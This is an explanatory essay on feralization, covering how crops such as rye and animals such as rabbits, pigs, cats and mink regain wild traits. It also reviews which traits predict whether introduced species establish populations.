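Earlier studies of northern Californian populations had suggested that feral rye came from a cross between cultivated rye and mountain rye, a wild perennial. Burger, Lee and Ellstrand (2006), in *Origin and Genetic Structure of Feral Rye in the Western United States*, tested this with 18 feral populations, seven cultivated varieties and four samples of mountain rye. The feral plants were genetically no closer to mountain rye than the cultivated ones, which suggests a purely domestic origin. They also formed a loose genetic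 group, so they may share an ancestor that had already begun to shed its seed. But the study used only 17 genetic markers, so it could have missed a small piece of wild DNA containing a shedding gene.

Burger, Holt and Ellstrand (2007), in *Rapid Phenotypic Divergence of Feral Rye from Domesticated Cereal Rye*, estimate that feral rye diverged from the crop in less than 120 years. Feral plants had smaller seeds and thinner stems and flowered later, whether or not the researchers exposed the young plants to the cold that normally prompts rye to flower. Late flowering may have sped up the divergence by reducing crossing with cultivated rye, which would bring back alleles that keep seed on the plant. The crop has also become less common, leaving fewer plants to cross with.

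Plants in different places may differ only because of soil or weather, so botanists grow them side by side in a "common garden", where most remaining differences should be inherited. Burger and Ellstrand (2014) planted feral and cultivated rye in three such gardens, in eastern Washington, northern California and southern California, and followed them for one season (*Rapid evolutionary divergence of an invasive weed from its crop ancestor*).

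Unlike the cultivated rye, all the feral populations typically shed their seed. At least one feral population also flowered later, grew shorter, put out more side shoots or made smaller seeds. Near the centre of the weed's range, every feral population produced significantly more seeds than the cultivated varieties. Feral rye therefore had higher *F* and *d* in the growth equation. Smaller seeds may have lowered *e* by producing smaller seedlings, but the abstract reports only one season of results, which is not enough to tell.

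Feral rye had also begun to diverge by region. Plants from the south did well in all three gardens, while those from the north did poorly in southern California. As a group, the feral plants varied more than the cultivated varieties, so Burger and Ellstrand doubt that selection acted only on variation already present within individual varieties. Crossing between varieties or new mutations could have produced some of the extra variation.

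Rye may have become feral more easily than most crops because it began as a weed. *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* describes how it spread through fields of wheat and barley and became a crop where it outgrew them. Weedy rye in south-western Asia still ranges from plants that shed all their seed to plants that shed none. *Stable isotope analyses (δ15N, δ34S, δ13C) locate early rye cultivation* suggests that the type of ploughing affected which plants did better. With light tillage, fallen seeds could sprout before farmers sowed the crop. Once farmers in Europe used heavier ploughs that turned the soil over, those seedlings died, and rye that kept its seed had the advantage because people harvested and sowed it along with the wheat. A weed that doesn't shed its seed can therefore survive in fields for centuries, but only if farmers keep sowing it by accident.

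### Maize and the maize-like weeds of Europe

Maize holds its seeds more firmly than rice or rye. Its kernels are fixed to a cob, and a tight husk covers the ear. If an ear falls and its kernels sprout, the seedlings come up in a dense clump and compete for light and water. If each abandoned plant dropped one ear and only two seedlings per ear could mature, half of all ears would have to escape animals, rot and frost to keep the population steady, even though each ear holds hundreds of kernels.

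Harvesting machines break up some ears and scatter loose kernels, which avoids the crowding, and maize plants grow from these kernels in the following year's crop. But the kernels have little dormancy, so one year of weeding or a frost after they sprout can kill nearly all of them. Farmers sow roughly 200 million hectares of maize a year, so a lack of introductions cannot explain why lasting feral populations are unknown.

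Weeds that look like maize have infested maize fields in western France and north-eastern Spain in recent decades, but they are a form of teosinte, maize's wild Mexican relative. Teosinte ears break apart into single seeds with hard cases. Genetic comparisons indicate that the weeds descend mainly from teosinte and have picked up some maize DNA, including an allele that helps them flower during Europe's long summer days. Some French plants have also gained herbicide resistance from maize.

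These weeds are therefore wild plants with some domestic ancestry, not feral maize. Maize alleles helped teosinte live in Europe, but the weeds' ability to spread seed came from teosinte. Thai weedy rice is somewhat similar, combining seed shedding from wild rice with upright growth from the crop. Other weedy rice, however, shows that rice can regain shedding without crossing with a wild relative, and there is no comparable evidence for maize.

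### Twenty-three weedy crops, turnips and ramie

Crops can become weeds without crossing with a wild relative. In the survey that Gering and colleagues cite, about half of the 23 weedy or invasive plants were endoferal, meaning they descended from one domesticated lineage. The proportion that arose without such a cross may be well above half, because the exoferal category includes crosses between two crop varieties as well as crosses with wild relatives. But a small wild contribution is easy to miss, and *Seed Shattering* points out that breeders who use wild relatives to improve a crop may accidentally introduce shedding genes.

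The survey cannot show whether crossing improves a crop's chances of becoming a weed, because it covers only plants that did, and nobody knows how many crossed and uncrossed escapes died out. It also covers only some of the known cases. Gay, Boitard and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic and Morphological Diversity in Spontaneous Populations of Brassica rapa*, cite evidence of feral populations in more than 45 crops.

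Gay and colleagues studied *Brassica rapa*, the species that includes turnips and bok choy. They collected 62 populations growing without cultivation in Algeria, Italy, France and Slovenia, and compared their DNA with that of 55 traditional varieties. The 45 from Algeria and Italy were genetically distinct from the crop and more diverse, as truly wild plants should be. The 17 from France and Slovenia were no more diverse than the crop and grouped with it.

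In nearly all cases, the French plants' closest relative was a French variety. This fits an escape from local fields much better than the other explanation for their resemblance to the crop, that they were its wild ancestors. In a common garden, the feral plants were intermediate between wild and cultivated ones, and their roots and germination may have partly reverted towards the wild form.

Many feral *Brassica* populations do not last. Gay and colleagues cite a New Zealand survey in which about 60% disappeared within two years. If that rate continued, only about 1% would survive for ten years. Roadsides could still have feral plants every summer because seed keeps arriving from nearby fields, much as escaped ewes can maintain a flock whose own λ is below 1.

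Ramie, an Asian plant grown for its stem fibre rather than its seed, adds a little evidence. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Ramie Fiber*, report that domestication, later breeding and feralization each left distinct marks on its genome. This resembles the low overlap in rice, but these marks do not show how well feral ramie persists.

### Weeds that still need a field

Weedy rice and feral rye have regained the ability to sow themselves, but most grow where farmers clear the ground every year. They resemble city pigeons, which breed without help but eat food and nest on buildings that people provide. Ploughing removes the perennial grasses and shrubs that would otherwise shade out an annual, and irrigation floods the paddies in which weedy rice grows.

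Changes in farming can therefore alter a weed's λ even if the weed itself stays the same. Weedy rice has become more common as farmers have switched from transplanting seedlings by hand to sowing rice directly in the field. Transplanted rice has a head start over seeds that sprout in the mud, and workers can more easily pull up plants growing between the rows.

Farm machines also spread the seed. *Advances in Research on the Biological Characteristics of Weedy Rice* reports that a combine harvester leaving an infested field carried an average of more than 5,000 weedy rice seeds into neighbouring fields. Feral rye spreads on combines too, and in poorly cleaned wheat seed.

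Some of the weeds' newest adaptations are useful only on farms. Herbicide resistance, for example, gives a plant no advantage where nobody sprays. In 52 weedy rice plants from Latin America, Qiu and colleagues found 11 changes in the gene that a common group of herbicides targets. Three of them also occur in herbicide-resistant rice varieties, so the weeds probably acquired those three by crossing with the crop.

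Feral rye may depend less on fields than weedy rice does, since it also grows along roads and in ditches, from which heavy rain can wash its seed into fields. But people disturb roadsides as well, and fields may keep supplying them with seed. A direct test would be to stop farming several infested fields, keep out new seed and count the plants for ten years or more, long enough for most of the dormant seed to run out.

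## How far and how fast wild traits return

Feral rye diverged from the crop in less than 120 years, and feral animals can change about as quickly. Some wild traits return only in part, some through different genes, and some domestic traits persist. Gering and colleagues note that Darwin doubted early naturalists' reports that feral animals and plants always return to the form of their wild ancestors. Evidence from DNA and skulls now mostly supports him.

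### Learning, selection and new alleles

A feral animal can come to resemble its wild ancestors within its own lifetime by learning or by growing up on a different diet. A population can also change when natural selection makes some of the founders' alleles more common, or when mutation or crosses with wild relatives introduce alleles that no founder carried.

| Source of change | Rough time scale | Inherited? |
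|---|---|---|
| Learning and growth | Days to one lifetime | No, though young can copy their parents |
| Selection among the founders' alleles | Tens of generations if the advantage is large | Yes |
| Crossing with wild relatives | One generation to arrive, then tens to spread | Yes |
| New mutations | Hundreds of generations in a huge population, far longer in a small one | Yes |

A simple model gives the time scale for selection. Suppose each copy of an allele raises an animal's survival and breeding by 10%. The ratio of that allele to its alternatives then grows by 10% each generation. For the allele to go from 5% to 95% of the population, the ratio must grow 361-fold, which takes about 62 generations. That is about 60 years for an animal with a one-year generation and 250 years for one with a four-year generation. With a 1% advantage, the same change takes nearly 600 generations.

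A new mutation has to arise and then survive its early generations, when chance eliminates most new alleles. In a population of *N* breeding animals, if the mutation arises at rate *μ* and has advantage *a*, the average wait for a copy that survives this stage is about 1 ÷ (4*Nμa*) generations. For a change to one particular DNA letter, *μ* might be 1 in 100 million. With a 10% advantage, the wait is then 250,000 generations in a population of 1,000 and 250 generations in a population of a million.

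Most changes within a century or two are likely to come from learning, alleles the founders already carried, or crosses. Crosses contributed to feral ramie. Su and colleagues report that 9.3% of its distinctive genetic variants come from wild plants and the rest from cultivated ones. Gay and colleagues consider it an open question how much feral plants in general adapt through existing variation and how much through new mutations.

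The hardest task in studying feral behaviour is separating learning from inheritance. Feral roosters, quails and guppies are more fearful, aggressive and alert to predators than domestic ones. But Gering and colleagues note that nobody has systematically compared the roles of learning and genetic change. Wild-caught feral birds have spent their lives avoiding cats, so they would probably be warier than farm birds even if their genes were identical.

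### Which domestic alleles rabbits lose

Rabbits provide the best evidence of selection against domestic alleles. *Selection against domestication alleles in introduced rabbit populations* (Andrade and colleagues, 2024) reports genome sequences from 297 rabbits, including domestic rabbits, wild rabbits from south-west Europe and six feral populations in Europe, South America and Oceania. All six feral populations had mixed wild and domestic ancestry, as do the Australian descendants of the rabbits introduced there in 1859. Selection in the wild had tended to remove the alleles that became more common during domestication.

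Alleles that did more harm to rabbits living in the wild had disappeared more completely from feral populations. Gross Hulth reports that albino and fully black rabbits, both common among domestic rabbits, are not typically found in these populations. A mutation that only dilutes the coat colour has little effect on camouflage and persists at considerable frequencies.

An allele can persist long after the trait it causes has become rare. A rabbit is albino only if it has two copies of the albino allele, and rabbits with one copy look normal. If every albino died before breeding, an allele that started at 20% would take about 95 generations to fall to 1%. Albinos would fall from one rabbit in 25 to one in 10,000. A sample of 100 rabbits would miss an allele at 1% about 13% of the time, so some alleles that seem absent may just be rare.

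Selection mostly acted on different parts of the genome in each population. Andrade and colleagues attribute this to the populations' complex ancestry and to the large amount of genetic variation that remained after domestication. Some of the strongest signals of selection shared between populations were near genes involved in neurons or brain function, and they suggest that selection removed variants linked to tameness. This is plausible, since tame rabbits are easy prey, but the location of a signal does not show which behaviour changed. Genes that work in the brain also tend to be long, so they are more likely to overlap a signal by chance.

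### Feral rabbits' skulls

Feral rabbits' skulls have not fully returned to the wild form either. *From wild to domestic and in between* (Sherratt, Böhmer and colleagues, 2025) compared the size and shape of 912 scanned adult skulls, using 52 points on each. Domestic rabbits had longer faces and smaller braincases for their skull size than wild rabbits, and feral rabbits were intermediate in both.

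| Group | Skulls | Variation in skull shape, relative to wild rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Wild, from Spain, Portugal and south-west France | 59 | 1.0 |
| Feral | 732 | 1.3 |
| Domestic | 121 | 1.9 |

Feral rabbits were also generally much larger than wild ones. Some of the largest came from Enderby Island, south of New Zealand, and from Argentina. Skull size was unrelated to latitude in the northern hemisphere and only weakly related to it in the southern, so cold does not explain the rabbits' size. Sherratt and colleagues suggest that a lack of large predators, chance differences between small founding groups, or new surroundings may have allowed more variation.

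A feral population founded by both wild and domestic rabbits would have intermediate skulls from the start, so such skulls do not show that feral rabbits are halfway through a return to the wild form. Sherratt and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how domesticated most founders were. They also counted all free-living rabbits outside the native range as feral, including those in Britain, so their definition covers the six "wild" rabbits that Thomas Austin's relatives caught in Somerset.

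### Genome scans of chickens and cats

When selection strongly favours an allele, the DNA around it spreads too, leaving a stretch of the genome with unusually little variation. Geneticists call this a selective sweep. Johnsson and colleagues looked for sweeps in 23 feral chickens from Kauai, whose ancestors include both domestic chickens and junglefowl, and then checked whether the same regions showed signs of selection in domestic chickens.

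| Sign of selection | Regions in Kauai's chickens | Regions that overlap a domestication sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Low genetic variety | 37 | 8 |
| Excess of rare alleles | 62 | 8 |
| Both | 17 | 5 |

Most of the 37 regions do not overlap the domestication sweeps, which suggests that life in the wild favoured changes in different genes from those that domestication had altered. The overlap is still much larger than expected. The sweeps cover about 0.5% of the genome, so fewer than one region should have matched by chance. Selection may have reversed domestic changes where the regions overlap, but feral birds could also have inherited the low genetic variation there from their domestic ancestors.

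The scan could also have missed some reversals. If many founders carried a wild allele with different DNA around it, the allele could become common again without much loss of genetic variation nearby. Johnsson and colleagues warn that chance can produce patterns similar to sweeps, so they cannot confirm any of the sweeps without DNA from before selection began.

About 25 of the 37 regions seem to come from domestic chickens and six from junglefowl. This suggests that some domestic alleles are useful in the wild. It does not show that they were better than wild ones, because Kauai's chickens have mostly domestic ancestry. Three genes in or near the regions are linked to comb size and another to broodiness. The comb attracts mates and is larger in domestic birds.

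Chance seems to have mattered more in island cats. In *Impact of feralization on evolutionary trajectories*, Nieto-Blázquez, Gómez-Suárez and colleagues (2024) compared 11 domestic cats with four feral cats from each of two islands, Dirk Hartog Island off Western Australia and Kaho'olawe in Hawaii. The Dirk Hartog cats differed strongly from the domestic cats in 105 genes, and the Kaho'olawe cats in 94. Nearly 30% of the genes in each set were related to the nervous system, but gene length could again explain part of this.

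Twenty genes were in both sets. If cats have about 20,000 genes, fewer than one would be expected by chance. Similar selection on the two islands could explain the overlap, but so could shared ancestry, since ships probably brought both populations from related stock. Nieto-Blázquez and colleagues also compared both islands with the same 11 domestic cats, so anything unusual about those cats would affect both comparisons.

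The researchers attributed about 81% of the most divergent regions on Dirk Hartog Island, and 85% on Kaho'olawe, to drift, meaning chance changes in how common alleles are. They attributed 9% and 2% to selective sweeps. Drift is a reasonable explanation for small, isolated populations, but these figures may overstate its role. The researchers assigned a region to drift when it lacked the patterns they expected from selection, and selection on alleles that are already common can leave little trace. Four cats per island are also too few to detect weak selection. *Correction* (Nieto-Blázquez, Gómez-Suárez and colleagues, 2025) replaces a figure that showed the same plot for both islands, but does not change the gene counts or percentages.

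### Coats and horns on St Kilda

Researchers have recorded the parents and fates of individual Soay sheep on St Kilda for decades, so they can observe selection more directly there. Gering and colleagues describe selection on the sheep's coat colour and horns. Dark sheep are larger than light ones, which should help them, but dark coats are becoming rarer. The coat gene lies close to DNA that affects size and fitness in opposite directions, and sheep usually inherit the two together.

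Gering and colleagues are inconsistent about coat colour in sheep. In their text they say dark sheep have higher fitness, but in their table they say selection favoured the light coat. In both places they report that light coats are becoming more common. They also note in the table that people had selected for the light coat, so a domestic trait seems to be spreading in an unmanaged flock, possibly without itself benefiting the sheep.

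Natural selection can preserve a domestic allele. People once favoured an allele of the gene RXFP2 that gives rams smaller horns. Rams with smaller horns mate less successfully but live longer, and rams with one copy of each allele do best overall, so neither allele disappears. If rams with two large-horn copies left 10% fewer young than rams with one of each, and rams with two small-horn copies left 30% fewer, the small-horn allele would settle at a frequency of about 25%.

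### Do feral animals regain larger brains?

Domestic mammals usually have smaller brains for their body size than their wild relatives, but the reduction may be less than older studies suggest. Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024), in *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, measured the brain cavities of 92 adult pigs and wild boars. Cavities were 18% smaller in mainland domestic pigs than in hunted wild boars, whereas earlier estimates were 30–40%. Even the 18% difference was not statistically significant in pairwise tests. Garamszegi and Kolm (2024), in *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog*, report that the dog's small brain is not clearly exceptional among canids.

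Gering and colleagues report that most feral mammals have not regained larger brains. The main cases, including the possible exceptions, are:

| Feral population | Time in the wild | Brain size |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos pigs | About a century | Still about 30% smaller than in wild boar for their body size, but the proportions of some regions have shifted |
| Australian pigs | Up to about 200 years | 14% smaller than in wild boar; no clear difference from domestic pigs |
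| Sardinian pigs | Uncertain | Larger than in the island's domestic pigs and wild boar |
| Polish mink | Under 50 years | Nearly the wild size relative to skull length |
| Dingoes | More than 3,000 years | Larger than in most dog breeds, but within the range of domestic dogs |

The Australian feral pigs that Cucchi and colleagues studied had clearly not regained the brain size of wild boar. They argue that the pigs' brains shrank further after release, as an adaptation to drought and scarce food, but the data do not establish this, because feral and domestic pigs did not differ significantly in brain size.

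Captivity within one lifetime does not seem to explain the small brains of domestic pigs. Cucchi and colleagues also studied 22 wild boars that were caught at six months old and kept in a stall or an enclosure until they were 25 months old. Their brain cavities were 6% larger than those of hunted boars, but the difference was not statistically significant. Captivity from birth might have had a different effect.

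Brain size is an imperfect guide to ability. Sardinia's feral pigs have more densely packed neurons in the part of the brain that processes smell, but they lack important proteins that wild boar use for smelling.

Mink, which people breed for fur, seem to show the fastest recovery. *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* (Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues, 2023) compared 292 skulls from wild American, farmed Polish and feral Polish mink. Relative to skull length, farmed mink had smaller braincases than wild mink, by 23% in males and 29% in females. In feral mink, the difference was only 7% in males and 8% in females.

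Feral mink's braincases became larger relative to their skulls because the mink became smaller overall while braincase volume stayed about the same. Males' skulls averaged 73.9 mm long on farms and 68.8 mm in the wild, but their braincases held about 1,275 and 1,272 mm³. Pohle and colleagues' method also exaggerates the change, because dividing braincase volume by the cube of skull length makes large mink seem small-brained. Judging by the difference between males and females, volume rises roughly with length to the power of 1.8. With that correction, farmed mink have a deficit of only about 10%, and feral mink have none.

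Dingoes may never have lost as much brain size as modern dogs. Smith, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *Brain size/body weight in the dingo (Canis dingo)*, measured 128 dingoes and found that their brains were larger than those of most dog breeds. *The Australasian dingo archetype* reports that one dingo had a brain 20% larger than that of a similar-sized domestic dog, and interprets this as consistent with ancestors that people had tamed but not domesticated. A comparison of two animals is weak evidence, but *The Australian dingo* also describes the domestication of the dingo's ancestors as unproven.

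### Why an old trait can use different genes

Many genes affect a trait such as wariness or body size, so a population can regain the wild form of the trait through different genetic changes. Suppose ten genes affect wariness, and breeding has left only the calm allele of three of them. Selection cannot act on those three until mutation or crossing introduces a wary allele. But if both alleles of the other seven are still present, selection can make the population warier within tens of generations. The animals may become as wary as their wild ancestors while still carrying the calm alleles of the first three genes.

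An exact reversal is also unlikely, because the mutation must occur at one particular DNA letter. If a change at any of 1,000 letters would have a similar effect, such a change should arise about 1,000 times as often. US weedy rice, for example, regained seed shedding while keeping the crop allele of its best-known shedding gene.

A population may also become feral without reversing a domestic change. Two mutations that breeders made universal in modern chickens are still common in the feral chickens on Kauai, alongside the alternative alleles. In mammals generally, only some of the candidate genes for domestication seem to be involved in feralization, according to a comparison summarised in *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial*.

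### Comparisons with the wrong domestic animals

Measuring how far a trait has returned requires knowing what the feral population's founders were like. Gering and colleagues point out that many researchers compare feral animals with domestic relatives that are not their source. Suppose some farm animals went feral in 1850, when farm animals' brains were 5% smaller than those of their wild relatives, and breeders then shrank the brains of the remaining farm stock until they were 15% smaller. The feral animals would now have larger brains than modern farm animals, even if their own brains had never changed.

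Comparing Poland's feral mink with modern Polish farm mink could overstate how far the feral mink have regained wild traits. Mink had been feral elsewhere in Europe since the 1930s, and many entered Poland from neighbouring countries, so the feral population partly descends from older or different farm stock. The origins of Australia's feral pigs are also uncertain, since settlers brought pigs from Europe, China and Timor.

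Hernández and Lavretsky (2026), in *Unknown Biases*, compared wild, feral and hybrid mallards and related ducks, and found that captive breeding and crossing can also seriously distort reconstructions of a population's past. Old farm skulls, museum skins and DNA from the founding period would be better starting points for studies of feral animals than whatever breed is easiest to obtain today.

### Traits that spread after the founders survived

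Even an accurate record of later changes would not show why the founders survived. Selection can remove a domestic trait from a population that would have survived with it. Suppose a release includes equal numbers of tame and wary animals that breed true, and the annual growth rate (λ) is 1.2 for the tame animals and 1.5 for the wary ones. Both groups grow, but tame animals make up only about 10% of the population after ten years. A geneticist would find strong selection against tameness, even though tame animals alone could also have established a population.

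If the tame animals' λ were 0.9 instead, a group without wary members would die out. In both cases, the later population would have few tame animals left. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to know how well the founders survived and bred in their first years, and compare them with founders from failed releases.

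## Which traits predict success across species

Comparing species also requires data on failed releases. The table lists 12 populations from the nine cases covered so far, including several that failed or never became self-sustaining.

| Population | Diet | Young per female per year | Defence against predators | Climate match | Predators present | Founders | Human food | Wild ancestry | Function lost | Outcome |
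|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits, Australia after 1859 | Many plants | 15 or more | Burrows, flight | Good in open country | Few on grazing land | 24 | Not needed | Mixed | None | Spread widely |
| Pigs, southern US | Very broad | 8–9 | Size, nest defence | Good near water | Coyotes, bobcats | Many | Crops help | Mixed in most herds | None | Spread widely |
| Goats, inland Australia | Grass and shrubs | About 2 (assumed) | Flight to rocks | Good | Dingoes in places | Many | Not needed | No | None | Spread widely |
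| Sheep, mainland Australia | Mostly grass | About 1 | Bunching, running | Good | Dingoes in places | Many strays likely | Not needed | No | Shedding of wool | No widespread population |
| Cattle, Amsterdam Island | Mostly grass | Under 1 | Size, horns | Good | None | 5 | No | No | None | Lasted until culled |
| Banteng, northern Australia | Grass and woodland plants | Under 1 | Size | Good | Dingoes, crocodiles | About 20 | No | No | None | Lasted, did not spread |
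| Cats, remote Australia | Many small animals | About 8 | Hiding, climbing | Good | Dingoes | Many | No | No | None | Spread widely |
| Dogs, Abruzzo | Refuse | About 6 | Wariness of people | Good | Foxes, wolves | Strays | Essential | No | Help from fathers, yearly breeding | Needed recruits |
| Chickens, Kauai | Broad | About 8 (assumed) | Roosting in trees | Good | Cats, pigs | Many | Probably helps | Mixed | Broodiness in some founders | Lasted, independence unproven |
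| Silkworms, Japan | Mulberry | About 500 | Very little | Good | Birds, wasps, ants | Very many escapes likely | Picked leaves | No | Flight, much crawling | No known population |
| Rye, western US | – | About 360 seeds | – | Good | – | Many | Ploughed land helps | None found | Seed shedding, since regained | Spread widely |
| Maize, worldwide | – | Hundreds of seeds | – | Good where grown | – | Very many | Ploughed land | No | Seed shedding, most dormancy | No known lasting population |

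The number of young predicts little by itself. Silkworms lay about 500 eggs and are not known to have gone feral, while feral banteng, which have at most one calf a year, have lasted more than 150 years. The number of founders does not reliably distinguish successes from failures either, since five cattle were enough to establish a feral population on Amsterdam Island. Recent wild ancestry is not necessary, as several lasting populations have none.

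The best predictor in these cases is whether a species has lost an ability it needs to live without people. Silkworms and maize can barely get their offspring to places where the offspring can grow, and rye became a weed only after regaining that ability. Climate match does not explain the failures in the table, because the failed populations also lived in suitable climates, but it may still be necessary for success.

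Breeding rate, defence and predators have to be considered together. Sheep and cattle both breed slowly, but an adult cow is much harder to kill. Pigs breed quickly, which helps them replace their losses. A single trait can therefore look unimportant across species even when it decides the outcome for one of them. These cases are also too few to measure how much each factor matters, especially since they were chosen to be varied.

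### Litter size and releases in mammals worldwide

In *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*, Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015) analysed 518 mammal species with complete data on breeding and lifespan, 172 of which people had introduced outside their native range. They examined separately which species people introduced, which of those established, and which of the established species spread. A species counted as established if at least one introduced population had persisted for as long as the species' longest recorded lifespan. They measured introduction effort by the number of places where people had released a species, and compared species released in four or fewer places with those released in five or more.

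The table gives the estimated probability that a factor had no effect or the opposite effect, so a low figure is strong evidence that the factor helped.

| Stage | Species | Larger litters | More litters a year | Longer breeding life | More release places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 518 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| Establishment | 149 | 0.9% | No clear effect | 8.9% | 0.0% |
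| Spread | 74 | 3.7% | 8.2% | No clear effect | 1.0% |

Larger litters helped at every stage, but only modestly. Each extra young per litter raised the chance of establishing by about 3.8% in relative terms. A feral sow has about 4.5 more young per litter than a Soay ewe, which would raise a 50% chance of establishing to about 59% if the effect compounds. The paper's figure for breeding life, 1.8% per extra day, cannot hold over long periods, because one extra year would multiply the chance several hundred times.

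The effect of introduction effort comes partly from the method. A species counts as successful if it succeeds in even one place, so species that people took to many places had more chances. More releases may also bring more genetic variety, which is how Capellini and colleagues explain why the effect continues at the spread stage.

People have mostly introduced fertile species with long breeding lives, so introduced mammals are a biased sample of all mammals. Because this sample includes fewer slow breeders, the study may underestimate how much litter size matters.

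Species that breed slowly can still establish populations. *Introduction, spread, and impacts of invasive alien mammal species in Europe* (Tedeschi, Biancolini and colleagues, 2021) reviews 16 established mammals that the European Union lists, or may soon list, as harmful invaders. Their average litters ranged from one young in sika deer and muntjac to 6.4 in muskrats. Because the sample includes no species that failed to establish, it cannot show how much a larger litter improves the odds of establishing.

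### Why climate and past success predict so much

In *Climatic suitability, life-history traits, introduction effort, and the establishment and spread* (2004), Forsyth, Duncan and colleagues compared 23 mammals that established on the Australian mainland with 17 that failed. The successful species had a larger area of suitable climate, were released more often, had larger ranges overseas and had a better record of establishing elsewhere. The researchers also built a model from nine candidate variables, adding the most useful first, and it kept only climate and introduction effort.

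Among the 40 species, fast breeding was linked to how widely a species spread once established, but not to whether it established. This partly conflicts with Capellini and colleagues' finding that larger litters help at both stages. Their larger study is better evidence on this point, because a sample of 40 species could easily miss an effect as small as the one they found.

Bomford and colleagues found the same four differences between successful and failed mammals in a comparison that also included New Zealand and Britain. In New Zealand, 28 species established and four failed, compared with 24 and 17 in Australia and 15 and 16 in Britain. With only four failures in New Zealand, reclassifying one species could noticeably change the result.

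These findings are useful for deciding which animals to keep out of a country. *Risk assessment models for establishment of exotic vertebrates* (Bomford 2008) turns them into a score out of 13 for birds and mammals entering Australia. Climate match adds up to six points, success overseas up to four, and range size up to two, and being a mammal adds one.

| Animal | Climate score | Total score | Risk category | Result in Australia |
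|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 6 | 13 | Extreme | Established |
| Cat | 6 | 12 | Extreme | Established |
| Pigeon | 6 | 12 | Extreme | Established |
| Goat | 5 | 11 | Extreme | Established |
| Guineafowl | 5 | 10 | Serious | Failed |
| Sheep | 2 | 8 | Moderate | Counted as established |
| Banteng | 3 | 6 | Moderate | Established |
| Camel | 2 | 4 | Low | Established |
| Llama (listed as guanaco) | 3 | 4 | Low | Failed |

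Camels and llamas have the same total score, but only camels established feral populations. The score leaves out introduction effort, which probably explains much of the difference, since people imported about 20,000 camels and far fewer llamas. Treating establishment as a yes-or-no outcome also hides differences in population size. Sheep and goats both count as established, although only goats have a feral population in the millions.

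The score is also partly circular for domestic animals, because a species that has gone feral in many countries can gain points for climate, range and past success from the same history. Bomford's instructions base the climate match of anciently domesticated species on their feral range overseas, if they have one. Sheep get only two points for climate, although farmers in the country being scored graze tens of millions of them.

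Past success in establishing populations is a good predictor, but it does not explain why a species succeeds. Bomford cites a review of 24 studies across six animal groups that found only three consistent predictors: climate or habitat match, success elsewhere and introduction effort. Diet, body size and offspring per year mattered in some studies but not in others. Small samples or real differences between animal groups could explain that inconsistency.

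### Gamebirds and slow-breeding birds

People introduced 52 bird species to mainland Australia, and 19 of them established populations. As with mammals, the successful species had better climate matches, more releases and larger overseas ranges. A model with five variables separated every success from every failure, but a perfect fit to 52 species may not hold for new introductions.

Gamebirds, which include chickens, pheasants, quail and guineafowl, did much worse than other birds. In Bomford's slightly different list for Australia, only one of 12 gamebird species, the peafowl, established a population, compared with 19 of the 42 other birds. This might suggest that chickens fail because of traits they share with their wild relatives, such as nesting on the ground.

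New Zealand's record weakens that explanation. Seven of the 20 gamebirds in Bomford's list established there, about the same success rate as for birds in general. The seven include turkeys, probably from farm stock. Chickens, which Bomford lists under red junglefowl, and guineafowl failed in both Australia and New Zealand. Differences in predators may explain part of the contrast between the two countries. In comparisons across islands, introduced birds failed more often where there were many kinds of predatory mammal.

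Fast breeding does not seem to help birds the way it helps mammals. *Fast life history traits promote invasion success in amphibians and reptiles* (Allen, Street and Capellini, 2017) reports that reptiles and amphibians with large or frequent clutches were better at establishing and spreading. It contrasts this with an earlier finding that successful introduced birds tend to have small clutches and divide their breeding among many attempts. A long-lived bird can lose one brood, or skip a bad year, and still breed later. Feral pigeons fit this pattern, since they lay two eggs at a time but raise several broods a year.

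Allen and colleagues also left out populations that probably received a continuous supply of released animals. This improves on Capellini and colleagues' lifespan rule, which might count a group like the Abruzzo dogs as established even if it depended on new strays.

Among introduced birds and mammals, species with large brains for their body size have tended to establish more often, perhaps because they adjust their behaviour more easily. But these comparisons between species do not show whether a species becomes less likely to establish when breeding shrinks its brain. Feral pigs, for example, do very well despite having smaller brains than wild boar.

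### Wild-caught and captive-bred cage birds

Most studies treat each species as a single unit, whether people released domestic or wild animals. Bomford's list for Australia combines dogs with wolves, and the one for New Zealand combines feral pigs with wild boar, so neither list can be used to test whether domestic stock does worse than wild stock of the same species.

Cage birds provide a closer comparison. Carrete and Tella (2008), in *Wild-bird trade and exotic invasions*, found that the most successful invaders in Spain were wild-caught species rather than the most common cage birds. Bomford reports that this difference was highly significant even though people kept far more captive-bred birds. Cardador, Tella and colleagues, in *The European trade ban on wild birds reduced invasion risks*, studied 398 non-native species introduced in two European countries between 1912 and 2015. The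 number of newly introduced species per year rose until 2005, then fell sharply after Europe banned imports of wild birds and traders switched to captive-bred ones.

This is fairly good evidence that captive breeding reduces the risk of invasion, but it does not isolate the effect of genetic change. Captive-bred birds may lack experience finding food and avoiding predators, and commonly bred species differ from wild-caught ones in other ways. Releasing wild-caught and captive-bred birds of the same species in the same place would be a better test.

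### Repeated releases on the Auckland Islands

The Auckland Islands, a cold, windy group south of New Zealand, have an unusually complete record of failed introductions. Sealers, settlers and farmers left animals there from 1807 onward, and ships later landed livestock as food for castaways. *Introduced land mammals and their impacts on the birds* (Russell, Horn and colleagues, 2020) compiles the results island by island.

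| Animal | Recorded introductions | Lasted to the present or until eradicated | Died out | Killed, removed or moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rabbits | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cattle | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pigs | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Goats | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Sheep | 15 | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Dogs | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Even goats and pigs failed most of the time. One cause was that many groups of sheep and goats were released with only two or three animals. Island size may have mattered too. Pigs still live on the main island (about 459 km²) but died out twice on Enderby Island (7 km²). The first Enderby population had lasted almost 50 years.

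Goats did slightly better than sheep, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the two species had been equally likely to succeed, both lasting populations would have been goats about a quarter of the time.

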